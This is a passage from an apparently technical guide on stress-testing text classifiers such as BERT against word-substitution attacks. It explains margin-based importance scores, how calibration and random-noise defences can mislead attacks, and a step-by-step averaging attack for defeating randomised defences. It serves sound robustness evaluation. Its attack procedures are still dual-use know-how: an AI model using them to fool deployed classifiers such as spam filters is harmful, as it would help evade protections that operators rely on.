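A word-substitution attack can use the margin m in the same way. The importance of a word becomes

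I(wᵢ) = m(X) − m(X without wᵢ)

and the attack keeps the replacement that lowers the margin most. In the review classifier at temperature 0.01, deleting "tired" lowers the margin from 275 to 53, an obvious effect even though the probability stays at 1. With two classes, TextFooler should then make the same edits as it would on a well-calibrated model, though with more classes its choices can differ.

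The margin has one clear advantage over calibration because calibration applies a single temperature to every text. If that temperature gives a typical text a margin of 3, a text with ten times the usual margin still has a margin of 30, and its probability still rounds to 1. Raina and colleagues don't report a margin-based version of their four attacks, so this advantage is an inference from the arithmetic.

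### With only probabilities or labels

Precise probabilities are almost as good as logits, because their logarithms equal the logits up to a constant. The tester can compute the rescaled probabilities directly:

p′_c = p_c^(1/Tₐ) / Σᵢ pᵢ^(1/Tₐ)

At a temperature of 0.1, the review classifier gives "positive" a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹². Taking logarithms recovers the margin of 27.5, and dividing by a Tₐ of 10 brings it back to 2.75. But if the interface rounds to four decimal places, it returns 1 and 0, and no formula can restore the margin. Rounding also erases the margin of an extremely underconfident model, since 50.00007% becomes 50.00%.

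Testers who have the model should therefore use its logits even if real attackers will see only rounded probabilities. This attack measures the robustness of the model itself, and a second attack through the real interface shows how much harder rounding makes the attacker's task.

Recalibration does not help an attacker who sees only labels, because changing the temperature does not change the labels. The attacker can instead run a label-only search or transfer attacks from a similar model with usable scores, although transfer attacks alone would have made DDi-AT look far more robust than it is.

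### Does a high training temperature make a model robust?

Raina and colleagues also propose training at a high temperature as a defence. The resulting model is saturated at a temperature of 1, so they recalibrate it before the attack and describe the remaining gain as genuine robustness. The table gives accuracies on Rotten Tomatoes for models trained with gradient normalisation.

| Attack | Trained at 1, recalibrated | Trained at 200, not recalibrated | Trained at 200, recalibrated |
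|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 32.40% | 38.87% | 35.83% |
| TextFooler | 18.79% | 56.62% | 26.83% |
| PWWS | 21.36% | 61.01% | 31.49% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11% | 67.20% | 35.18% |

After recalibration, the gains are between 3 and 14 points, with a loss of one point in clean accuracy. A transfer test showed no sign of remaining disruption: the recalibrated model had 46.90% accuracy on texts TextFooler had rewritten to fool the ordinary model, well above its 26.83% under direct attack.

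On AG News, however, a higher training temperature made the model less robust. Raising it from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy from 29.46% to 23.50% under TextFooler and from 43.00% to 37.58% under PWWS. When Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 news items, a temperature of 20 instead raised accuracy under TextFooler from 32.33% to 38.33%, and a temperature of 100 lowered it to 30.33%. They do not explain the difference. On two sentence-pair tasks, the best gains were about as large as the spread between training runs.

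Their tentative explanation is that a high training temperature pushes the logits of the classes further apart, so an attack must change them more to flip the prediction. That can't be sufficient, because multiplying any trained model's logits by 100 also pushes them apart without changing any predictions. If the gain is real, training must also have changed how the logits respond to individual words.

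"Genuine" is also a strong word for a result based on four attacks with similar greedy searches. Raina and colleagues did not try beam search, a gradient attack or the margin. The choice of attack can matter a great deal, since TextGrad succeeded almost twice as often as TextFooler against Hou and colleagues' adversarially trained BERT model. Raina and colleagues have shown that some of the gain survives after they correct the temperature.

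Image research gives more reason for caution. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at temperatures up to 100 and attacked it at a temperature of 1. Under a 20-step gradient attack with cross-entropy, the model trained at 1 had zero accuracy, while the model trained at 100 had 94.29%. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack, the accuracy of the model trained at 100 was only 37.32%.

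Even 37.32% is probably much too high. The same Carlini-Wagner attack left the model trained at 1 with 19.19%, although the gradient attack had shown that its true robustness was zero. Xuan and colleagues write that the robustness does not hold against targeted attacks, which push the input towards one chosen class. They note that the DLR loss in effect chooses such a target, but they give no results for it.

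Replications from 2025 and 2026 of the calibration check on text classifiers are hard to find. In at least one benchmark, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) tested the defence again. They trained models at a temperature of 10, attacked them with TextAttack's default settings, and do not report recalibrating them. The table compares their TextFooler results with Raina and colleagues' recalibrated ones, for the same film reviews and training temperature.

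| Model | Wang and Lin, undefended | Wang and Lin, trained at 10 | Raina and colleagues, trained at 1 | Raina and colleagues, trained at 10 and recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.94% | 35.27% | 21.01% | 25.88% |
| RoBERTa | 6.75% | 42.40% | 17.01% | 21.96% |
| DeBERTa | 9.94% | 47.84% | 18.79% | 23.23% |

The gains are 31 to 38 points in the benchmark and 4 to 5 points after recalibration. The figures are not strictly comparable because the two groups trained their models differently, but most of the benchmark's gain could well be illusory.

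Wang and Lin also treat a higher query count as a sign that a model is harder to attack. For the embedding model BGE-M3, the defence raised TextFooler's average on these reviews from 94 queries to 171. Saturation could have the same effect, because an attack that can't measure its progress works through the whole text. Repeating the attacks on rescaled logits would show how much of either increase reflects real robustness.

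## Testing defences that randomise their answers

Recalibration repairs an attack only if the model always returns the same scores for the same text. Some defences deliberately vary the scores between queries by adding random noise inside the model, or by replacing or hiding random words before classifying the text. Attackers usually counter this by averaging over randomness, also called expectation over transformation (EOT), which means repeating each query and using the mean score.

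### How noise misleads the importance ranking

AdvFooler, the defence by Hoang and colleagues, adds new random noise to the hidden layers of a trained classifier each time the classifier processes a text. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ν. The defender raises ν until clean accuracy has dropped by a chosen amount, 1% in the experiments, without retraining the model. With the noise, classifying the IMDB test set took 77 seconds instead of 75.

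A first-order approximation shows what this does to an importance score. Write the correct class's score as f(X) = g(h(X)), where h turns the text into a hidden representation and g does the rest. A small noise vector v changes the score to

g(h(X) + v) ≈ f(X) + a · v

where a is the gradient of g at h(X). The attack subtracts the score of the shortened text, where the gradient is b, and each query draws its own noise. The measured importance is then

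I_noisy ≈ I + a · v₁ − b · v₂

Each term aⱼvⱼ in the product a · v₁ has variance νaⱼ², and the two noise vectors are independent, so

variance of I_noisy ≈ ν(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

Hoang and colleagues' theorem and proof both give the variance as ν(‖a‖ + ‖b‖), but the norms should be squared. Doubling all of a model's scores doubles the noise in them and so quadruples the variance, whereas under the printed formula the variance only doubles. The error doesn't affect their experiments, but it would mislead anyone who used the formula to plan an attack. When both gradient norms are 0.1, for example, the formula overstates the variance tenfold.

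TextFooler queries the original text once and uses that score for every word, so v₁ shifts all the importance scores equally and doesn't change their order. Only the noise in the scores of the two shortened texts can change the order of two words. If each of these two scores has standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation σ√2.

In the earlier review, "Wooden actors slowly recite tired jokes", the importance scores of "tired" and "wooden" are 0.15 apart. With σ = 0.05, one noisy measurement of each puts them in the wrong order only 2% of the time. "Slowly" and "recite" are 0.02 apart, so they end up in the wrong order 39% of the time. Noise should therefore disrupt the ranking most in long texts, where many words have small effects. In one news item that Hoang and colleagues show, the most important word was "Airlines" without the noise and "Yesterday" with it.

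The randomness also makes the choice of replacement less reliable. If 50 candidates are equally good and σ is 0.05, the one that scores best will on average appear 0.11 better than it is. The attack treats this chance difference as progress and keeps the word.

### AdvFooler's measured results

The table shows results for BERT. The attacks could change up to 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a film review, and could make at most 50 queries per token.

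| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, AdvFooler | Queries, undefended | Queries, AdvFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 36.8% | 50.1% | 317 | 701 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 46.5% | 53.4% | 338 | 753 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 11.9% | 49.1% | 439 | 2,759 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 8.9% | 40.7% | 367 | 2,645 |

The gains are much larger on IMDB, which fits the point about long texts. Ranking the words takes the same number of queries with or without the defence, so the extra queries come from the replacement stage, where the attack tries word after word without success. Hoang and colleagues interpret the higher query counts as a sign that the model is harder to attack, but a misled search would also produce them.

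Clean accuracy on AG News fell 1.5 points, from 95.14% to 93.67%, although the paper's table lists a drop of 0.53, apparently from a different baseline. Under TextFooler on IMDB, accuracy ranged from 25.6% to 49.1% depending on where in the network Hoang and colleagues added the noise. Their main BERT results use the position that did best against TextFooler. A setting that looks best against one attack may just be the one that disrupts that attack most.

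The checks for overconfidence would not have caught this, because AdvFooler's scores are reasonable on average. Its expected calibration error on AG News was 2.3%, compared with 3.9% for the undefended model. Only comparing repeated importance rankings would reveal the problem.

### Random substitution and masking: certificates and measurements

Other defences randomise the text itself. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, swap a random share of the words for random synonyms, both in training and in use. Their method, RSE, comes with no certificate. These are the accuracies of a recurrent network on IMDB:

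| Attack | Ordinary training | RSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 87.0% |
| Random synonyms | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| PWWS | 26.3% | 82.2% |

The guidance in PWWS gives it a 54-point advantage over random substitution on the ordinary network, but less than one point on the defended one. Training on random synonyms may have removed many real adversarial examples, or the noise may have made the guidance useless. We can't tell which from these figures.

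Some designers say they want to disrupt the attacker's search. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, replace 25% of the words during training but 30% when the model is in use, because then "our aim is to perplex the heuristic attack mechanism". This may be a sensible way to slow an attacker down, but it makes a standard attack a poor measure of the model's robustness.

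Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, use random synonyms to obtain a certificate. Their smoothed classifier gives the class that the underlying model chooses most often across random rewrites of the text. When an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the pool of random rewrites changes only partly, because the two words share many neighbours. Let q be the largest share of the pool that the attacker can change. The vote share of any class can then move by at most q, and the answer is safe if

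share of correct class − share of runner-up > 2q

Suppose the vote is 95% to 5%. The lead is 0.90, so q must stay below 0.45. If each substitution leaves 90% of a word's neighbours in place, five substitutions leave 0.9⁵ = 59% of the pool unchanged, so q is 0.41 and the text is certified. With six substitutions, q rises to 0.47 and the text is no longer certified.

For BERT on IMDB, Ye and colleagues certify 87.35% of reviews even if the attacker replaces every word. They say accuracy under TextFooler must be at least that high, but this is only guaranteed if TextFooler picks its synonyms from SAFER's table, which it normally doesn't. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, measured 23.8% for SAFER with BERT on IMDB under TextFooler. Hoang and colleagues measured 50.5% with their tighter limit on changed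 words, and Bao and colleagues 88.1%. These figures don't contradict the certificate, because it covers a different set of word substitutions. The certificate is also statistical, because it relies on a sample of SAFER's random rewrites.

RanMASK, introduced in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), hides random words instead and needs no synonym table. It certifies more than half of AG News texts against any change to five words, and more than half of the film reviews in SST-2 against any change to two. High masking rates make this possible. If 90% of the words are hidden, about 0.9⁵ = 59% of the masked copies contain none of five altered words, so the attacker can't influence those copies. At a masking rate of 40%, the figure is 1%. *MaskPure*, a 2024 study of a related defence, reports that raising the rate from 40% to 90%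 on AG News lowers RanMASK's accuracy from 96.2% to 91.1%, while the median certified number of changed words rises from one to five. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank search results.

Certificates aside, RanMASK's measured robustness depends heavily on what the model returns. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) compared two versions, one that averages the logits of the masked copies and one that returns their votes:

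| Masking rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, averaged logits | Accuracy under attack, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| 90% | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

With 5% of the words hidden, nearly all the copies probably agree, so the vote stays close to unanimous whatever the attacker changes. The attacker then encounters the same ties as with an overconfident model. With 90% hidden, the copies disagree more often, the vote share carries some information, and voting adds only 10 points. The benchmark recommends averaged logits for demonstrating that a defence works. Moon and colleagues evaluated their defence, RSMI, with averaged logits, and found that voting would have raised its accuracy under TextFooler by 8.5 to 22.4 points.

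### The averaging attack

An attack on a randomised model can keep the greedy search and replace every single score with a mean:

1. Turn off any cache in the attack software, submit the original text about 100 times, and record the standard deviation σ of the score.
2. Submit each shortened text k times and rank the words by their mean scores.
3. Submit each candidate replacement k times and keep the one with the lowest mean.
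4. Treat a label change as provisional until the mean score is also on the wrong side of the boundary.
5. Test the finished rewrite with fresh queries, because the scores that selected it are partly luck.

The mean of k scores has standard deviation σ/√k, so the difference between two such means has standard deviation σ√(2/k). To separate two words whose true scores differ by Δ by two standard deviations, the attack needs

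k = 8σ² / Δ²

| Gap Δ between two words (σ = 0.05) | Chance of wrong order with one query each | Queries per word for two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 24% | 8 |
| 0.02 | 39% | 50 |
| 0.01 | 44% | 200 |

With 50 queries per word, the chance of misordering the two words whose scores differ by 0.02 falls to about 2%. Using k = 50 throughout would raise the full search of the six-word review from 31 queries to 1,550. Most of those queries would be wasted, since the words that matter most stand out after one or two. A more efficient attack queries every word a few times and uses the remaining queries on words with similar scores near the top of the ranking.

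An attacker who sees only labels can also average, by counting how often the model returns each label. This takes many queries, about 1,600 per text to distinguish a 92% share from a 90% share by two standard deviations. But randomness can help this attacker, because a model that doesn't randomise would return the same label every time and counting would reveal nothing.

The result of averaging scores over repeated queries depends on the defence. AdvFooler's noise has mean zero, so to first order the mean score is the undefended model's score, and an attack that averaged perfectly would rank words as it would without the defence. With SAFER or RanMASK, the mean is the smoothed classifier's score, and that classifier may really be harder to fool than the undefended model.

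Hoang and colleagues write in their limitations section that they did not consider an attacker who repeats queries to estimate each word's importance. But they report such a test in an appendix, where they average the model's answers over repeated queries in TextFooler and in TextBugger, an attack that changes characters as well as words. They do not state how many samples the attacks averaged.

| Dataset | Attack | Undefended | AdvFooler, ordinary attack | AdvFooler, averaging, same query budget | AdvFooler, averaging, ten times the budget |
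|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextBugger | 35.2% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 40.5% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 36.8% | 50.1% | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| IMDB | TextBugger | 9.2% | 42.4% | 59.5% | 38.6% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 11.9% | 49.1% | 59.7% | 41.2% |

(For TextFooler on IMDB, the appendix gives 40.7% as the ordinary result. That is BERT-Attack's figure in the main results, so the table uses the main results' 49.1%.)

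With the same query budget, averaging made the model look far more robust, because the attack ran out of queries before it had changed enough words. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the adaptive attack had failed. With ten times the budget, the attack removed about two-thirds of AdvFooler's apparent gain on AG News, but on IMDB it removed only 11% under TextBugger and 21% under TextFooler. The larger budget may still have been too small for IMDB, because long reviews need more samples per word, but this is a guess.

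Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited practical use against AdvFooler. That is fair for an attacker who pays for each query or risks being blocked, but a tenfold increase in queries is weak evidence that the model is robust. Athalye and colleagues made the same point about attacks that take ten seconds instead of one.

A tester who has the model can skip the averaging and switch off the noise during the search. Hoang and colleagues did this with the gradient attack HotFlip, then tried the resulting texts on the noisy model. Its accuracy on AG News was 48.3%, compared with 60.8% when HotFlip searched using the noisy model. On IMDB, the figures were 77.3% and 84.4%. The undefended model scored 37.7% on AG News and 59.3% on IMDB. The defended model's remaining advantage could come from rewrites that only just fool the noise-free model and stop working when the noise is switched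 back on.

### Does averaging help less in text?

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that it does. Their defence replaces a random 25% of a text's words with synonyms whenever a detector flags the text as suspicious. Their averaging attack makes five random versions of each candidate text and uses the mean of the five scores.

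| Attack | Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, averaging attack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | MR (film reviews) | 66.2% | 60.1% | 6.1 |
| TextFooler | SST-2 | 72.3% | 65.8% | 6.5 |
| TextFooler | IMDB | 89.2% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| TextFooler | MNLI | 68.1% | 63.4% | 4.7 |
| BERT-Attack | MR (film reviews) | 60.5% | 53.1% | 7.4 |
| BERT-Attack | SST-2 | 65.1% | 59.3% | 5.8 |
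| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 85.4% | 82.6% | 2.8 |
| BERT-Attack | MNLI | 66.5% | 60.2% | 6.3 |

The undefended model's accuracy on SST-2 was 36.2% under TextFooler, so averaging recovered only 6.5 of the 36 points that the attack had lost to the defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that averaging helped so little because the set of meaningful rewrites is finite. Few adversarial examples may survive the randomisation, and an attack may not find them in a limited number of queries. They also say that averaging works on images because it estimates a gradient, whereas text attacks try combinations of words and have no gradient to estimate.

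The argument about gradients conflicts with their own account of the defence. They write that randomisation confuses the scores by which an attack ranks words. If so, averaging should help by making those scores accurate again. Another of their experiments lets a reader estimate how much of the defence works this way. They applied the randomisation either once, to finished adversarial examples, or to every query during the search, this time without the detector. These are BERT's accuracies on SST-2:

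| Attack | No randomisation | Random synonyms, finished examples | Random synonyms, during search | Back translation, finished examples | Back translation, during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 36.2% | 59.6% | 74.5% | 76.6% | 36.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8% | 35.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 8.5% |

Replacing words with random synonyms undoes many finished adversarial examples, which is a real effect on those texts. Randomising during the search adds another 15 points under TextFooler and 33 under BERT-Attack, but much of that gain probably comes from disrupting the search. Back translation (translating the text into another language and back) worked better than random synonyms on finished examples but did not help during the search. Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to the translator, a neural network that the attack can also fool. A translator also usually returns the same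 paraphrase for the same text, which may help the attack by giving it consistent scores.

Their point about the finite search space is weaker than it sounds, because even a short review has far more versions than an attack could try. Experiments are needed to show whether enough of those versions survive the randomisation. The query limit is a fair practical objection, but they don't specify how many queries they mean, and AdvFooler's results show that averaging can appear to help or hurt depending on the query budget.

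The attack also had two weaknesses. Averaging five samples reduces the noise only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. In the example with a gap of 0.02, that lowers the chance of a wrong order from 39% to 26%. Also, as the paper describes it, the attacker rewrites the text at random before submitting it, and the defence may then rewrite it again, so the scores are for texts with more random changes than the defence alone would make. Submitting the same candidate several times would have been a cleaner test.

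Moon and colleagues found that averaging has a much larger effect in text. In a study of RSMI, they trained models that hide M random tokens and average the predictions for k masked copies of the input. The table gives attack success rates, so higher numbers mean a weaker model.

| Hidden tokens M | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.65% | 97.95% | 99.68% | 100% |
| 2 | 76.57% | 90.84% | 93.11% | 96.27% |
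| 3 | 70.05% | 86.34% | 90.08% | 92.76% |
| 4 | 65.34% | 78.86% | 79.74% | 82.64% |
| 5 | 68.35% | 86.31% | 90.70% | 96.26% |

They conclude that the random-masking model's robustness comes largely from obfuscating the attack. Here the model does the averaging instead of the attacker, but the attack receives the same kind of steadier score. The comparison probably understates the effect, because at k = 1 a single unlucky draw can count as a success, which should have favoured the attack.

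Most of the rise had already happened at k = 5, so the small sample can't be the whole explanation for Wang and colleagues' result. Their defence changes a quarter of the words, which probably creates much more noise than hiding a few tokens, and the required k grows with the variance. They also trained their classifier on randomised texts, so some of its robustness may be real. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that text is special. The 65.8% on SST-2 is best read as an upper bound from a fairly weak averaging attack. Repeating the attack with 20, 50 and 200 samples, and increasing the budget to match, would show how loose that bound is.

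RSMI should be tested in the same way, because Moon and colleagues attribute part of its robustness to a sampling procedure that makes it harder for an attack to estimate the best direction. On AG News with RoBERTa, that procedure raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 64% to 74.1%.

### When does a random model count as fooled?

A randomised model can give different answers to the same text, and it answers wrongly with some probability e. In the six-word example, the rewrite "Rigid actors slowly recite worn jokes" has a mean probability of 0.46 for "negative". With normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the model calls it positive 79% of the time. Whether the rewrite counts as an adversarial example depends on the tester's criterion.

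| Chance e that one answer is wrong | At least one wrong answer in 10 tries | Majority wrong in 5 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 97% | 16% |
| 79% | almost 100% | 93% |

Standard attack software stops at the first wrong answer, which can make a randomised model look less robust than it is. If a search makes 31 queries and each has a 5% chance of a wrong answer, it will report a success 80% of the time even if it has found nothing useful. When Moon and colleagues took rewrites that had fooled RSMI and ran them 1,000 more times, the model classified most of them correctly in each run. Hoang and colleagues may have found an extreme case when they applied RanMASK's masking to an ordinary BERT model, without the usual averaging or training. Accuracy under attack on AG News was 0%, perhaps because a model that can't handle heavily masked text soon gives a wrong answer whether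 or not the attack has any effect.

A majority vote removes these accidents, but it can make a defence look better than it is if the attack isn't designed to produce a wrong majority. Hoang and colleagues used the majority of five answers to score an attack that uses only the model's labels. This attack starts from a text that the model gets wrong and moves it back towards the original while the label stays wrong. Noise can produce a wrong label for a text that the model would usually get right, so the attack goes one step too far and the final text fails the vote. Accuracy rose from 58.3% without the defence to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the amount of noise. An attack that repeated each query before taking a step would probably have stopped sooner and done better.

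The criterion for a successful attack should depend on the threat model. A spammer can send the same message ten times, so a rewrite that passes the filter 30% of the time is good enough, and the tester should report the chance of at least one error in ten tries. If the attacker has only one try, the natural measure is the probability of an error on that try. Requiring errors in a majority of runs makes sense if the deployed system also takes a majority vote.

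In most cases the clearest figure is the average of 1 − e over all test inputs, estimated with fresh queries on the attack's final texts. Ten answers to each of 1,000 texts are enough to keep the standard error from the model's randomness to at most half a percentage point. The unchanged originals should get the same number of queries, because a randomised model also makes some random errors without an attack.

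## Making the attack strong enough and reporting the result

An attack whose search works can still overestimate robustness if its settings allow too few queries, too few candidate words or too simple a search. Some settings, such as the similarity threshold, are part of the threat model. A stricter threshold permits fewer rewrites, so the true robustness R rises. A simpler search doesn't change R but raises M, the share of texts whose adversarial examples the attack missed. Testers should therefore fix the threat model before running the attack, then make the search within it as strong as possible.

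### How much ordinary settings change the result

A query cap can describe a real attacker's budget, or it can simply save the tester time. Either way it has a large effect. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, ran TextFooler against BERT with three caps per dataset, using 500 texts from each:

| Dataset | Average length | Query caps | TextFooler's success rate at each cap |
|---|---|---|---|
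| MR (film reviews) | 20 words | 50, 100, 150 | 13.7%, 51.9%, 73.2% |
| AG News | 43 words | 100, 200, 300 | 16.1%, 36.2%, 55.9% |
| Yelp | 152 words | 200, 400, 600 | 32.2%, 63.0%, 80.1% |
| IMDB | 215 words | 400, 700, 1,000 | 40.3%, 66.0%, 75.0% |

On a 20-word review, the importance ranking takes about 20 queries, so a cap of 50 leaves about 30 for trying replacements. The cap can also change which attack looks stronger. On film reviews, TextBugger succeeded more often than TextFooler with a cap of 50 queries (32.6% against 13.7%) but less often with a cap of 150 (63.3% against 73.2%).

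*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight label-only attacks, each limited to 100 queries per review. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model, the best attack succeeded on 3.9% of Yelp reviews. The reviews are about 150 words long, so the attacks had less than one query per word, and the low success rate is weak evidence that the model is robust.

The limit on altered words matters just as much. When Hou and colleagues let TextFooler change 5% of the words in SST-2 sentences, or one word in a 20-word sentence, it fooled BERT on 14.6% of them. At 30%, it fooled BERT on 86.7%. The success rate of their own gradient attack, TextGrad, rose from 31.6% to 95.8% over the same range.

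Different limits on how many words an attack may change probably also explain why the two 2026 papers report such different results for an attack called LeapAttack. Both ran it against BERT on the MR film reviews, with 100 queries per text. Guo, Zhong and colleagues report a success rate of 93.6%, with an average of 17% of the words changed in successful rewrites. Liang and colleagues report a success rate of 37.6%, with an average of 5% changed.

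*Searching for an Effective Defender*, the 2021 benchmark of text defences, raised the number of candidates per word step by step for five attacks. Accuracy fell little further beyond 50, which became the benchmark's standard setting. The test used an undefended BERT model, so attacks on a defended model may need more than 50.

### Similarity thresholds and human judgement

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* asked people in 2020 whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, below the study's standard of 4. One rewrite turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction".

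The study then tightened the filters until people agreed that the altered text kept its meaning. It left the search unchanged but raised the minimum similarity between word vectors from 0.5 to 0.9, raised the minimum similarity between sentences to 0.98, and added a grammar checker.

| Dataset | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters | Human rating, original | Human rating, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
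| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Most of the drop came from the word-vector threshold. Removing it brought the attack's success rate on IMDB back up to 87.1%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 15.0%.

The study concludes that models are relatively robust to existing synonym attacks when the rewrites must preserve meaning and grammar. That holds for the rewrites that passed the filters, but very few did, and many good paraphrases are not among them. On film reviews, the strict attack averaged 27 queries, most of them probably used to rank the words. A genetic search with over 4,400 queries per review raised success only from 10.6% to 12.0%, so the greedy search had missed little among the allowed rewrites.

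The filters also make mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that a similarity model can score a good rewrite too low, so the attack discards it, or a bad one too high, so the attack counts it as a success. A stronger search tries more rewrites, so it is more likely to find one that fools both the filter and the classifier.

People therefore still need to check a sample of the successes. In the LBA study, ten volunteers labelled rewrites of 50 film reviews for each of five label-only attacks. They gave the original label to between 62.8% and 70.4% of the rewrites. A rough correction multiplies the two rates:

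valid success rate ≈ success rate × share of successes that keep their label

For the best of the five attacks, this gives 93.6% × 70.4%, or about 66%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because people also mislabel some unaltered reviews.

### The cap of candidates times length

*Searching for an Effective Defender* also set a query cap that later evaluations have adopted:

Q = K × L

Here K is the maximum number of candidates per word and L is the number of words in the text. A greedy search replaces each word at most once, so it needs roughly K × L queries to finish. With 50 candidates per word, a 20-word review gets a budget of 1,000 queries, and a complete search would take at most 1,021.

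The benchmark's other reason for the cap is that hardly any model stays accurate when an attacker can make a very large number of queries, so unlimited searches would be unfair to defenders. Athalye and colleagues' objection to artificially low limits on computation also applies here, because the cap can hide a model's weakness.

The cap favours one kind of search over others. Beam search tries every candidate in every position before making its first change. On the 20-word review, that takes up to 1,000 queries, which is the entire cap, though filters usually remove many of the candidates. Genetic and particle swarm searches did poorly under the cap in the benchmark's preliminary tests and were left out.

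A defence can also benefit from the cap just by making the search longer. Suppose it adds noise to the scores, so the attack has to average ten scores to get a usable one. Scoring the original review and its 20 shortened versions then takes 210 queries. The remaining 790 are enough to test 79 candidates, which covers one word and part of a second. All the adversarial examples may still exist, but the attack runs out of queries before reaching them.

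This happened when Hoang and colleagues averaged over AdvFooler's noise without raising the query budget. When a defence increases the number of queries needed for each useful score, the tester should raise the budget by at least the same factor.

### Comparing search methods and defences fairly

A new attack often changes the candidates, filters and search together, which makes it hard to tell which of them improved. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared searches with everything else held constant. The table shows its BERT results for two of the nine combinations of dataset and candidate source. HowNet and WordNet are dictionaries that supply the substitutes, and the query counts are averages over successful attacks.

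| Search | MR, HowNet: success | MR, HowNet: queries | Yelp, WordNet: success | Yelp, WordNet: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 48.8% | 49 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 53.6% | 59 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy, PWWS ranking | 73.6% | 205 | 58.2% | 395 |
| Greedy, every position tried at each step | 78.6% | 214 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 81.2% | 632 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
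| Genetic algorithm | 80.0% | 1,670 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Particle swarm search keeps a pool of altered texts and moves each towards its own best version and the best in the pool. Across the whole study, it needed about six times as many queries as beam search, and its success rate was 1.2% higher on average.

On film reviews with HowNet substitutes, 46% of the attacked texts survived a search using TextFooler's deletion ranking, but only 19% survived beam search with the same model and permitted rewrites. With a much stricter set of candidates, the deletion ranking succeeded on 17.0% of film reviews, while beam search, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm search all succeeded on 21.8%. When such different searches agree, they have probably found nearly everything that the constraints allow.

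The study recommends beam search for texts of a sentence or two. For longer texts it recommends the faster ranking methods if time is short, and beam or particle swarm search otherwise.

The 2026 comparisons concern label-only attacks, and they show that different searches can have the same success rate when they share a starting point. In the LBA study, all five label-only attacks began with the same random substitutions, so they had the same success rate, 90.7% on film reviews at 50 queries. They differed in how far they then reduced the changes to the text. Rewrites from an older genetic attack still altered 31% of the words, while those from LBA, which keeps resampling the altered positions instead of fixing them one by one, altered 14%. With a limit of 15% on altered words, their success rates would no longer match.

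Defences also need to be compared under equal settings. *Searching for an Effective Defender* tested eleven defences with the same limits and gave none of them access to the attacker's synonym list. With access to the list, three defences were 11 to 16 points more accurate against TextFooler on AG News. SAFER's accuracy, for example, fell from 46.6% to 31.8% when it had to use a different list. A real defender can't choose the attacker's synonyms, so the lower figure is more useful.

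### Searching until the score stops falling

A curve of adversarial accuracy against the number of queries shows whether the attack had finished, which a single accuracy figure doesn't. The tester can plot the whole curve from one long run by recording how many queries each successful attack took. If accuracy is still dropping at the end of the curve, as it was for TextFooler at 150 queries on film reviews, the query budget was too small.

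A flat curve is necessary but not sufficient, because the curve for greedy search flattens once the search has gone through every word, whether or not adversarial examples remain. The tester should then widen the search, such as by using beam search with 4, 8 and 16 texts kept at each step, and check that accuracy stops falling.

Restarting a failed attack from a different point gives it more chances to succeed. If one run has a 20% chance of fooling the model on some text, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent runs will. Hou and colleagues ran TextGrad for 20 steps, drew 20 texts from the result, and restarted from a different random point if all 20 failed, up to ten times. Most texts needed at most two restarts. A greedy search would otherwise repeat the same path, so its restarts can use a random word order or begin from a text with one random substitution.

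For short texts the tester can often try everything. With n words, m candidates per word and at most k changes, the number of versions is

N = Σ C(n, j) × mʲ, for j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j words out of n. Take a 20-word review with ten candidates per word after filtering. If the attacker may change two words, there are 19,201 versions, including the original, which a model the size of BERT can classify in minutes. Three changes allow about 1.16 million, which is still feasible for a small sample of texts.

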